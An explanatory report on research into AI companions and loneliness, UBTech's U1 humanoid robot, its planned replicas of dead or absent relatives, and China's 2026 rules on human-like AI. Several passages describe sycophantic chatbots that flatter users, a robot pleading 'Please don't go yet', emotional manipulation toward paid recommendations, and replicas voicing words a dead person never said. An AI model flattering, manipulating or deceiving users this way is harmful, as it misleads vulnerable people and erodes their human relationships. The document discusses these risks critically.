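Most of the good evidence on companion AI comes from chatbots, which researchers can give to hundreds of people cheaply. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned people to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they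 liked.

Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks (a coefficient of −0.02, on a scale from 1 to 4), and so did the time people spent socialising. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the season or something else could have caused both changes. People who talked to it for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study was not an experiment.

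*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports more favourable results. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 after either kind of conversation. It did not change significantly after YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. Only 54 people remained in the chatbot group after exclusions, but the result held when the researchers included most of the excluded people.

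In a longer experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week. They were about 6 points less lonely after each conversation than before it. However, loneliness fell at least as fast over the week in a control group that only filled in the questionnaire, so the daily reductions did not visibly accumulate.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested why the conversations helped, using three chatbots built on the same language model. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no effect. Most of the difference came from whether people felt heard. A U1 could also make people feel heard if its conversation is good enough.

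Newer trials have mostly tested for effects that last for weeks, and have found little. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which first-year students texted another student, chatted with a supportive bot or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. The bot expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved the students' mood, but only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared a companion chatbot with word games. The chatbot made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

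*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, and had British adults talk to one version every weekday for a month. People who talked to the warm versions ended up no less lonely than those who talked to the cold ones. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found a very small benefit from Flourish, an app that students used to look after their well-being.

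In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked ChatGPT users' access to AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference was still there two weeks later.

The table compares these trials. Some effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

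| Trial | People and length | Compared with | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one session | 1,381 in three groups; 15 minutes | A chatbot for grammar and arithmetic | Fell by 0.50 standard deviations more |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 676 who finished; 7 days | A questionnaire only | About 5 points out of 100 lower just after chatting |
| UBC | 296 in three groups; 2 weeks | A one-sentence diary | No difference |
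| Guingrich and Graziano | 183; 3 weeks | Word games | No difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028; 4 weeks | Colder versions of the chatbot | No significant difference |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Students; 6 weeks | A control group | Slightly steeper fall |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625; 2 weeks | One day without AI | 0.10 standard deviations lower without AI |

Researchers find clear benefits when they ask people how they feel minutes after a conversation with a chatbot, but the effect is close to zero when they ask weeks later. None of the trials found that chatbots made the average user much lonelier.

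### Why heavy users are lonelier

A chatbot can make people less lonely even if its heaviest users remain the loneliest, because lonely people use it more. Suppose that chatting lowers everyone's loneliness by 2 points out of 100. If heavy users start at 50 and light users at 35, they finish at 48 and 33. Researchers who surveyed them only at the end would find heavy users 15 points lonelier, even though the chatbot had helped both groups equally.

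Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting loneliness, but this solves only part of the problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week will probably become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. The adjustment can't account for the break-up, so the extra loneliness looks like an effect of the extra chatting.

Heavy use may also do some harm by replacing time with other people. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who began using chatbots more for company later reported more emotional isolation. But on a broader measure of social connection, the link ran only the other way, with poorly connected people turning to chatbots. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory.

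*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those still heavily engaged with the app spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The links were weak, and the researchers measured contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and then turned to the app.

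Selection can also hide benefits, because most trials give a chatbot to people who never asked for one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people chose between an AI and a human partner, and some were then assigned the kind they had not chosen. AI support was better only for people who had wanted it. People who buy a U1 have chosen it, so most trials may underestimate what they would gain. For the same reason, praise from satisfied owners would be a poor guide to how the robot would affect someone who did not choose it, such as a widow whose son bought it for her.

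### Robots and older people

Studies of physical robots have found larger effects than the chatbot trials, but the evidence is weaker. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash combined 19 studies with 1,083 older people and found that robots and voice assistants reduced loneliness by an average of 0.59 standard deviations. More than half of the studies had no control group, and many gave the device to 20 people or fewer. The pattern of results suggests that small studies with disappointing findings went unpublished. The effect was weaker for people in their own homes than for those in nursing homes and hospitals, which supports UBTech's plan to sell to care facilities more than its plan to sell to families.

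The best-known of these robots is PARO, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and sound but does not talk. In a 12-week trial with 40 people in New Zealand, it reduced loneliness by 7 points more than the usual activities did, on a scale from 20 to 80. Sony's robot dog AIBO also reduced loneliness in a small American trial. People can evidently take comfort from a robot that doesn't talk, perhaps because they can stroke it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports that a care-home trial of Pepper, a humanoid that talks, found no significant change in loneliness. That trial lasted only two weeks and had 12 people in the robot group, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

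ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion with a moving head but no face, is closer to the U1 in purpose. New York State gave it to several hundred older residents, and in 2023 the state's Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness. This probably means that 95% of users said it helped, since hardly anything could reduce loneliness itself by 95%. There was also no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement ElliQ caused.

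Murayama and Takase ran the trial whose participants most resemble UBTech's intended customers. They recruited 73 lonely people, with an average age of 82, who lived alone in and around Tokyo, and gave half of them a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group, less than half the effect in the PARO trial. But human operators working in shifts wrote the robot's replies, and relatives could send messages through it. The trial therefore shows that lonely people benefit from regular contact with someone who answers kindly, but not that software can replace that person.

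Some newer robots use AI for conversation. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which those with an AI care robot became less lonely than those without. Data from another robot, Hyodol, showed no significant improvement. People in London and Osaka who discussed a companion robot that uses a language model liked the idea of company, but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation and privacy.

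It is still unclear whether having a body makes a conversational machine better at reducing loneliness. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed devices that converse with older people. Loneliness fell by 0.48 standard deviations in four studies of robots and by 0.27 in six studies of voice assistants, chatbots and on-screen characters. The estimate for robots is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.94, and only one study in the review used a large language model. A review by Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between pet robots, humanoids and voice assistants. A proper test would compare the same conversation software in a robot and in a loudspeaker, but neither review includes one.

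A more vivid companion might strengthen the bad effects as well as the good. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which both the benefit and the damage were greater with augmented reality, which places a virtual figure in the room, than with text.

### Dependence, withdrawal and loss

Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence on dependence. Over the month, people found the warm chatbots less engaging but felt sadder about parting from them. In 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. Warm chatbots that held emotional conversations, which is roughly what UBTech is selling, produced one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people, compared with cold chatbots that discussed politics.

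Attachment is not harmful in itself, since people also become attached to dogs. The warm chatbots did not measurably worsen users' average health, and in Guingrich and Graziano's trial the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. But people in Kirk's trial who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health after a month than those who discussed politics. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made no difference to health. UBTech expects the U1's memory to make it a better companion, but a month may have been too short for any benefit from memory to appear.

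The evidence that AI draws people away from others is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants, participants saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues the questions they would have put to ChatGPT. Most participants had been using AI for work and information, so a machine can displace human contact without offering companionship. However, the BOCCO emo robot had no significant effect on how often its users saw or phoned friends and family. A person who gets one visit a month has little contact to lose, and a robot could encourage them to call someone.

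A partner that always agrees may make time with other people less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems for three weeks with either a chatbot that supported their views or a neutral one. Users of the agreeable chatbot saw other people just as much but enjoyed it slightly less, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, said relationships with AI were "way better" because the AI was always positive.

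UBTech could avoid this by training the U1 to disagree when it should. The neutral chatbot shows this is possible, but a robot that disagrees may not sell as well. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Many said it understood them best.

Owners may also grieve when a service ends, as families found when the maker of the Moxie robot closed. In Kirk's study, 44% of participants took up an optional chance to say goodbye to the chatbot after only a month of short conversations. Pets die and friends move away too, and people rightly think them worth having anyway, but a company can end a robot's service for every owner on the same day to save money.

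### People who have no one else

The best argument for the U1 is that some people would otherwise have no one to talk to. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, noted that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated older adults. The stronger results in nursing homes fit her suggestion. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. But people with few ties often turn to a companion because they are already unhappy, so this finding has the selection problem described above.

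There are also cheaper ways to provide human company. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers phone people two to five times a week for about ten minutes. Over five years, a U1 Lite would cost about 66 yuan a day before repairs and electricity, enough to pay a caller for at least two hours at China's minimum wages. A daily phone call therefore seems the better purchase for most isolated people. The robot's advantages are that it is available in the middle of the night and may suit people who find strangers difficult or are ashamed to need them.

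### What applies to the U1

The U1 would probably also relieve loneliness in the short term. That relief depends on feeling heard, which the U1 could provide if its replies are quick and sensible. It might do so even if its emotion recognition is unreliable, since De Freitas's chatbot worked from text alone. The U1 may also bring no lasting benefit, although people in those trials typically chatted for a few minutes a day, while a U1 would be in its owner's home. That could make the robot more comforting or harder to give up.

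The results for PARO and ElliQ are harder to apply to the U1. A human face encourages people to expect human understanding, so the U1 could disappoint users in a way that a robot seal like PARO is unlikely to. PARO is also light enough to hold in one's lap, and care home staff can pass it around to get residents talking to each other. The reviews cover no robot that is both adult-sized and realistic enough to pass for a person at a glance. A separate review, *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, found only one study of any humanoid robot, and it was a case study.

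No trial of the U1 itself appears to exist. UBTech's release cites none, and humanoid.guide noted that the report it relayed mentioned no trials with older people. Deliveries are so recent that there has been little time to run one in private homes.

A trial of whether the U1 reduces loneliness would be affordable. Detecting a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations would take about 64 people with a robot and 64 without, and 64 U1 Lites cost 7.7 million yuan at retail. Detecting a small effect of 0.2 would take about 390 people in each group. UBTech plans to donate 100 robots in 2026 to people including older adults living alone. It could choose the first recipients by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. However, these robots are to be copies of particular people, so the results would reflect grief as well as loneliness.

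## The plan for replicas of dead or absent relatives

At the launch in June, UBTech announced that it would give away 100 customised U1s in 2026, each made to look and sound like a particular person, and donate more every year. Its English release calls the people being copied only "designated individuals". The company promises to recreate them with "3D facial reconstruction" and "voiceprint-based identity replication", and to give each robot its own long-term memory so that it can provide psychological support.

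The release does not mention death, but 艾凌馨 (2026) writes in the Chinese article *优必选：一场关于“孤独与两性关系”的商业化实验* that the 100 robots can copy the looks and voices of relatives and friends who have died. The published lists of recipients also differ.

| UBTECH's English release | Cheng's report for KrASIA |
|---|---|
| Older adults living alone | "Empty-nest" seniors |
| Children growing up apart from one or both parents | Not listed |
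| Families facing difficult circumstances | Not listed |
| Not listed | Families that have lost their only child |
| Not listed | Families of officially recognised martyrs |

Martyrs here are people whom the Chinese state honours for dying in its service, such as soldiers, police officers and firefighters. Both lists give examples, so both may be drawn from a longer list. But they imply different robots, because a martyr's mother would receive a copy of someone who has died, while a child whose parents work in another city would receive a copy of someone who is alive and could still phone.

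Children probably cannot receive a U1. UBTech restricts every version to adult buyers and users, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026). China's rules on human-like AI also forbid companies from offering minors virtual relatives, as 界面新闻 (2026) reports in *全球首款全尺寸超仿生机器人亮相*. The government published those rules in April, more than two months before UBTech announced the plan.

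UBTech's staff have given different answers about whether customers can buy a replica. The day after the launch, 顾 reported that customer service at the JD.com shop offered only custom hair, clothes and make-up, because the robot's structure and moulds ruled out other changes for the time being. In November, staff at a trade fair in Wuzhen told 界面新闻 that buyers could have a face of their choice if they paid extra and supplied permission to use the likeness. UBTech may have solved the mould problem by then, or the staff at the fair may have been too optimistic. Neither answer covered a copied voice or memories, and UBTech has published no price for any of this.

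The company does not appear to have reported giving any replica to a family by early December 2026. Some foreign coverage was premature. *Цифровое утешение* (Бородина, 2026), for example, presented androids for the bereaved as something Chinese inventors had already made. A hundred replicas would be only 5% to 7% of the U1s UBTech expects to deliver this year, but each would need its own face, and the company was already struggling to produce enough good skins for its standard robots.

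### Making the face and body

UBTech has not published a list of what a family must supply. *В Китае хотят заменять умерших людей роботами* (Life.ru, 2026) mentions photographs, video, sound recordings and phone calls, the materials current methods would need.

A living person can sit for a 3D scan, which measures the face directly. For someone who has died, software has to work out the shape from photographs. Many programs build on a method that Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter published in 1999. They scanned 200 faces and calculated the average face, along with the main ways in which the others differed from it. Any new face is then approximately

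face = average + a₁ × difference₁ + a₂ × difference₂ + …

The software adjusts the weights a₁, a₂ and so on until a picture of the 3D face matches the photograph. Wojciech Zielonka and colleagues (2022) used a newer method to reconstruct faces from single photographs with a typical error of about a millimetre, which is close enough for a recognisable likeness. But a photograph from the front shows little of how far the nose projects, so the software uses a projection typical of similar faces, and an unusual nose comes out more ordinary than it was. Photographs from several angles reduce this problem if they date from about the same time.

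The family also has to choose how old the replica should look. If a man died at 40, his parents' best photographs of him may be from his wedding at 27. They would have to decide whether the replica should look the age he was when he died or younger.

Next, a technician turns the digital face into a mould, casts the silicone, paints it and adds the hair. A film studio could do this for a motionless head. The U1's head is harder because a narrower face might not fit over its motors, and UBTech would have to retrain the software that controls the skin. Even then the robot would smile like any other U1. Copying the person's own smile would require video of it and a mechanism that could reproduce it.

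The body is a more obvious limit, because UBTech makes the full-size U1 in only two heights. A replica of a grandmother who was 155 cm tall would be 13 cm taller than she was, and neither body could represent a child who died at eight. Height would matter less for the U1 Lite, but it would still have the shoulders of a standard adult.

### Copying the voice

The voice is the easiest part to copy. In 2023 Chengyi Wang and colleagues at Microsoft showed that a model trained on 60,000 hours of speech could imitate a new speaker from a three-second recording. The model converts the recording into a numerical description of the voice, which is roughly what UBTech means by a voiceprint, and then generates new speech to match. When Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played people real voices alongside AI copies, listeners judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time.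 But the voices belonged to strangers, and a widow would probably be harder to fool with a copy of her husband's voice.

A short sample captures the sound of a person's voice but little of how it varied. If every surviving recording is a cheerful New Year message, the software must invent how the speaker sounded when tired or worried. Recordings of ordinary phone calls also lack the higher frequencies, so the software has to guess them. According to reports in 2024, the Taiwanese musician Bao Xiaobai had a recording of only three sentences, all in English, to work from when he recreated his daughter, who had died at 22.

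Some people left no recording. In 2016 Nishogakusha University in Tokyo and Hiroshi Ishiguro presented an android of the novelist Natsume Soseki, who died in 1916. They took the face from his death mask and based the voice on his grandson's. UBTech might have to do something similar for the family of a soldier who died decades ago.

### Copying memories and manner

Engineers can make a language model imitate a person by storing facts about the person as notes for the model to look up, or by training the model further on the person's own messages so that it picks up their phrasing. A manager at the Hangzhou company 心识宇宙 told 谢 that such methods can gradually copy an individual's traits, and that preserving a real "me" with AI is already a reality. She is in charge of the company's growth, so she has a reason to overstate what it can do.

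Her claim is more plausible for the living. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting copies predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. However, this result concerns opinions on standard questions, and the method depended on an interview designed for the purpose, which is impossible with someone who has already died.

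Families usually have chat messages instead. Twenty messages a day for five years would give the model 36,500 examples of how a father wrote to his daughter. The messages would include much less about how he spoke to his wife, and perhaps nothing about anything he hid from them both.

Suppose a daughter sold her father's flat after he died and asks his replica whether he minds. His old messages can't contain the answer, so the model will produce a likely one, and a model trained to comfort people will probably say he forgives her. UBTech could train the robot to reply that it doesn't know what he would have thought. That would be more honest, but the robot would no longer sound like her father when she wanted his answer.

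### The existing Chinese trade

Chinese companies already sell on-screen copies of the dead. Zeyi Yang (2024) reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Sun Kai, a co-founder of the Nanjing company Silicon Intelligence, has a weekly video call with a digital version of his mother. The early technology limited the copy to a few prepared lines, such as asking whether he had eaten. Sun said that his mother used to repeat the same questions when she was alive, and that hearing them again moved him, even though the copy could not hold a conversation.

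The news agency AFP reported in December 2023 that Super Brain, another Nanjing company, charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for a basic avatar, which took about 20 days to make. Customers could also have video calls in which an employee was made to look and sound like the dead person. By the tomb-sweeping festival in April 2024, some people were offering simple moving pictures of the dead for as little as 20 yuan, according to the *Guardian*. A U1 Pro costs 8 to 17 times as much as Super Brain's basic avatar did, before any charge for a custom face.

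AFP also met Seakoo Wu and his wife, the sort of family Cheng's list describes. Their only son had died of a stroke at 22 while studying in England. At his grave they played a recording in which an AI copy of his voice said something he had never said himself, that he knew how much they were suffering because of him. The couple were among a growing number of Chinese people using AI in this way, and Wu hoped to build a version that could recognise him as its father.

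Some families have used Super Brain to hide a death from an elderly relative, who thinks her son is still phoning. This may spare a frail person a shock, but she cannot mourn him or consent to the deception. A robot could hardly be used in the same way, because it would have to be delivered to her home.

### What research on grief suggests

There is little research on people who use these services. *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), by Anna Xygkou and colleagues, reports interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots, some of which imitated the person they had lost. Most found the conversations helpful and knew that they were talking to software. Some felt more able to see other people, because they no longer worried about burdening friends with their grief. The study can't show how often chatbots help mourners, because it covered only ten people, all of whom had chosen to use one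 and agreed to talk about it. People whom the chatbots upset may have been less willing to take part.

Even a much larger set of favourable accounts would be hard to interpret, because grief usually eases without treatment. Marie Lundorff and colleagues (2017) pooled 14 studies and estimated that about one bereaved adult in ten develops prolonged grief disorder, in which intense longing continues to disrupt life long after the death. Most of the others would feel better after a year with or without a replica, but many of those who had one would credit it for the improvement.

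The families on UBTech's list are probably at higher risk than that. Manik Djelantik and colleagues (2020) put the rate at 49% after unnatural deaths, such as accidents, disasters and killings. Many of the studies they reviewed recruited survivors of wars and disasters, so the figure may be too high for other families. Still, the relatives of a firefighter killed at work are much more likely than most mourners to need help, and more likely to be harmed if a replica makes things worse.

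Since the 1990s many psychologists have accepted that mourners can keep a "continuing bond" with the dead, for example by talking to a photograph or asking what a mother would have advised. Psychologists previously thought that mourners had to detach themselves. The kind of bond seems to matter. Nigel Field and Charles Filanosky (2010) surveyed 502 bereaved adults and distinguished between carrying the person within oneself, as an example or a source of comfort, and sensing them as physically present, as when someone hears a dead husband's footsteps. Carrying the person within was associated with personal growth, and sensing their presence with known risk factors for prolonged grief. A replica seems closer to a sensed presence. But the survey questioned people only once, and the association may arise because people in worse distress are more likely to sense the dead.

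Better evidence supports the idea of a farewell conversation. Katherine Shear and colleagues (2005) tested a therapy for severe, lasting grief in which patients imagine talking with the person who died and speak both parts. Among 95 patients, 51% of those assigned to this therapy responded, compared with 28% of those assigned to a standard psychotherapy. The imagined conversation was only one part of the treatment, and a trained therapist guided it. Patients also knew that the replies were their own. A replica would supply the replies instead, which might make the conversation easier or remove what made it useful.

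### Arguments over copying the dead

In TechRadar's *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot*, Ulanoff (2026) called robot replicas of loved ones "a hard no" and summed up the launch as an imperfect mix of cool and creepy. *Meet the mass-produced humanoid robot that wants to steal your face*, in Tom's Guide, describes a shudder at the thought of a robot with the face of a loved one, dead or alive. These reactions suggest how a visitor, or a brother who was not consulted, might feel on meeting the robot, but they are weaker evidence of how the person who asked for it would feel. Sun, for example, values his weekly calls, which many people would also find disturbing.

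艾凌馨 argues that death ends a relationship and the living have to carry on with the loss, whereas a replica postpones the farewell and leaves the loss unfinished. She also says UBTech is aiming at the people most likely to become dependent, such as parents who have lost their only child. Defenders could answer that people already visit graves and keep voicemails for years, and few of us would call that a refusal to mourn. But a replica, unlike a grave, can answer its visitor and ask when they are coming back. The danger also depends on how the family uses the robot. Having one conversation to say what went unsaid is close to what Shear's patients did, but there is no such support for sharing a flat with a replica for ten years.

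In the Digital Shaman Project, which the Japanese artist Etsuko Ichihara began in 2015, a Pepper robot wears a printed mask of a dead person's face and imitates their speech and gestures for 49 days, the traditional Buddhist mourning period, then says goodbye. The people it imitates record their material while they are alive, so they know what they are agreeing to. UBTech, by contrast, promises "long-term" companionship in its release, with no planned end.

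The philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann (2022) argued in *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* that companies should be required to treat imitations of the dead as medical devices, for use under supervision by people with prolonged grief. This may be too strict for a 20-yuan video, but it suits a robot that UBTech advertises as psychological support. Yet Humanoid.guide's *UBTECH unveils UWORLD U1 humanoids with claimed 13,361 orders* points out that the company's release describes neither clinical validation nor a procedure for getting consent from the people the robot copies.

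Consent matters because a replica can attribute statements to a dead person who never made them. Even if this can't hurt the dead, it can mislead their relatives. Families already speak for the dead, as when an aunt tells a bride that her father would have been proud, but everyone knows the aunt is guessing. When a robot says "I'm proud of you" in his voice, the guesswork is hidden, and the bride may later remember the words as his. UBTech could reduce the problem by limiting the replica to recorded stories and statements, but this would remove most of its conversation.

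Relatives may also disagree about a copy. A widow might want a robot of her husband, for example, while a son avoids her home because of it. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when fans made AI videos of the singer Qiao Renliang, who died in 2016. His father asked them to stop because the videos caused the family renewed pain.

Paid recommendations would make the problem worse. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) imagined a woman who uses a free imitation of her grandmother and finds it recommending a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice. Their example is fictional, but James Zhou does plan to earn income from the U1's recommendations. Most people would find it hard to ignore a sales pitch from a replica of their dead mother. UBTech could rule out paid recommendations by replicas at little cost.

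A child would have more trouble understanding what the robot is. Mark Speece and Sandor Brent (1984) reviewed studies of how children understand death and concluded that between the ages of five and seven, most come to understand that death is permanent and that a dead body no longer functions. A four-year-old who hears a replica of her dead father talking in the living room has good reason to doubt her mother's word that he died. Older children can enjoy a pretence without believing it, and a boy who never knew his father may long to hear his voice. Recordings of his father would let him hear it without any invented replies.

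If the replica stopped working, the family might grieve a second time. Owners may grieve the loss of any companion robot, but the grief would probably be worse if the robot had their son's face. The body would remain after the software stopped, so parents would have to keep a motionless silicone copy of their child or decide how to throw it away. A family that received the robot as a gift might have little say over how long UBTech maintained it.

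### Copies of people who are still alive

Most of these objections change when the person is alive. The family is not using the robot to put off a farewell. A father working in another city can agree to be copied, sit for the scan and answer hours of questions. If the robot tells his daughter that he will be home for New Year, she can ring him to check, and he can have any mistake corrected.

A replica of an absent father could make his absence easier for everyone except the child. About 67 million children in China were living apart from one or both parents at the 2020 census, mostly because the parents had moved for work. A robot that listens patiently every evening could make a tired father's ten-minute call seem disappointing, and he might call less often if he thinks the robot is filling in for him. The robot could also encourage contact by asking the child to phone him or saving a question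 for his next call.

Some absent people have chosen to stay away. AFP reported that one Super Brain customer had asked for a copy of her former boyfriend. A parent who left after a violent marriage, or an adult daughter who has cut off contact, has reason to refuse a replica and, unlike a dead person, can still say so. UBTech's phrase "designated individuals" doesn't specify who designates them. A replica of a living person should require that person's permission, whatever the family wants.

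A U1 with the father's face could also carry his live voice during a call instead of imitating him, much as an operator spoke through Ishiguro's Geminoid. The rest of the time it could stay silent or speak as an ordinary U1, so the child would always know when she was talking to him. But a video call does nearly the same thing for free and shows his real face. The price of one U1 Pro would also pay for about 340 return trips home at 500 yuan each.

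## Chinese rules on human-like AI and personal likeness

China's main regulation on companion AI took effect on 15 July 2026, two weeks after the U1's launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued it in April as the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. The final text covers AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction.

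The CAC had published a draft in December 2025, and it changed several provisions that matter for the U1.

| | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products or services for emotional interaction | Services for continuing emotional interaction |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed if a guardian agrees | No virtual relatives or partners; other services need a guardian's consent for under-14s |
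| Older people | No imitation of the user's relatives or other people they know | No such ban; providers must give guidance, warnings and help |
| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider must intervene, but not necessarily with a human |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to take a break | Reminder to watch the time |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
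| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

### Whether the measures cover a robot

The final text no longer mentions "products", so a literal reading might exclude a robot that a customer buys outright. But even if the U1's body is a product, its conversation is a service, because it depends on what UBTech keeps supplying after the sale, including its cloud model.

段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, take a similar view in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. They advise companies that one product can fall under several sets of rules, and give a care robot with a lifelike face as an example. The CAC does not appear to have ruled on the question. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, propose putting "products" back into the definition. The change would matter most for a robot that worked entirely offline, since its maker might not supply any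 service.

The final text also omits the draft's definition of a provider. Dong and Wang want separate duties for companies that deal with users and companies that only supply the underlying model. Under their proposal, UBTech would have the heavier duties because it deals with users, even if another company supplied the U1's large model.

Whether the rules cover a U1 depends on how it is used. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft left open whether it covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The CAC addressed this by excluding customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction. A U1 that greets visitors in a car showroom would therefore probably be exempt, while one used as a companion at home would not. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not protect owners abroad.

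A robot may not need stricter rules on emotional dependence than a chatbot. 段 and colleagues argue that text leaves users freer to imagine the companion they want, so a body may reduce attachment. They make an exception for highly realistic robots that look like a particular person, because these combine several risks. In their view, the main risks a body adds are physical danger and constant sensing in private rooms, for which China's data law has no detailed guidance yet.

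### What UBTech has to do

UBTech must tell users that they are dealing with AI and remind them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. The full text of the rules applies the two-hour reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says it is required only when a user shows signs of dependence. If a user does show such signs, UBTech must also remind them prominently that the replies come from AI.

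These rules suit a phone better than a robot. The U1 has no screen for a pop-up, so it would have to speak the reminder. It is also unclear whether two hours of continuous use means two hours of conversation or includes time the robot spends sitting silently beside its owner. On battery power, the U1 would reach the two-hour mark only once or twice per charge.

The user must also be able to end a conversation easily, including by voice. If an owner told the U1 to stop and it replied "Please don't go yet", UBTech would break the rule. This safeguard is useful because the U1 can speak without being prompted.

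If a user becomes extremely upset, the service must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide, or faces a serious financial loss, UBTech must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A sad face would not meet that standard, which helps because emotion detectors can raise many false alarms. UBTech has to collect these contact details at registration, but some of the isolated people it hopes to serve may have no one to list.

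The measures forbid providers to flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. A service also must not aim to replace social contact. Both rules are hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to distinguish excessive flattery from ordinary kindness and show that it caused the harm. The measures also ban using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions, and this rule is easier to apply to James Zhou's plan for paid recommendations. The robot could mention concert tickets, but probably could not act upset to pressure its owner into buying them.

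UBTech restricts the U1 to adults, but children will visit or live in some owners' homes. Providers must take effective steps to recognise underage users and switch the service to a mode for minors, which must offer time limits and parental controls. A robot with cameras could try to estimate a child's age, though it would have to analyse the child's face.

Several of UBTech's privacy promises are legal duties. The measures require encryption or similar protection, and users must be able to copy and delete past conversations. Conversation data may not be given to third parties unless the user explicitly consents or a law provides otherwise. The measures restrict training on user data less than the draft did. Training on a remark about a diagnosis would need separate consent, because health information is sensitive under China's Personal Information Protection Law, but training on a remark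 about a favourite singer would not. 段 and colleagues point out that many companies previously trained on users' data unless users opted out, and may now have to change that practice.

If UBTech ends the service, it has to give users advance notice or, if that is impossible, publish an announcement promptly. The measures do not require the company to offer refunds, release decryption keys or keep the robot working offline, so an owner could not use them to keep the U1 talking.

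UBTech must also assess the safety of a new service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. The measures do not require UBTech or the regulator to publish the report. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, a little more than the price of one U1 Pro. An order to suspend the service would hurt UBTech much more, but it would also silence its customers' robots.

### Replicas for older people

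The draft would have blocked much of UBTech's plan to give replicas to older people living alone. It forbade services that imitated an older user's "relatives or specific acquaintances", as CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* words it in English. The final measures contain no such ban. They require providers to guide older people in healthy use, warn them prominently of safety risks and respond promptly when they ask for help.

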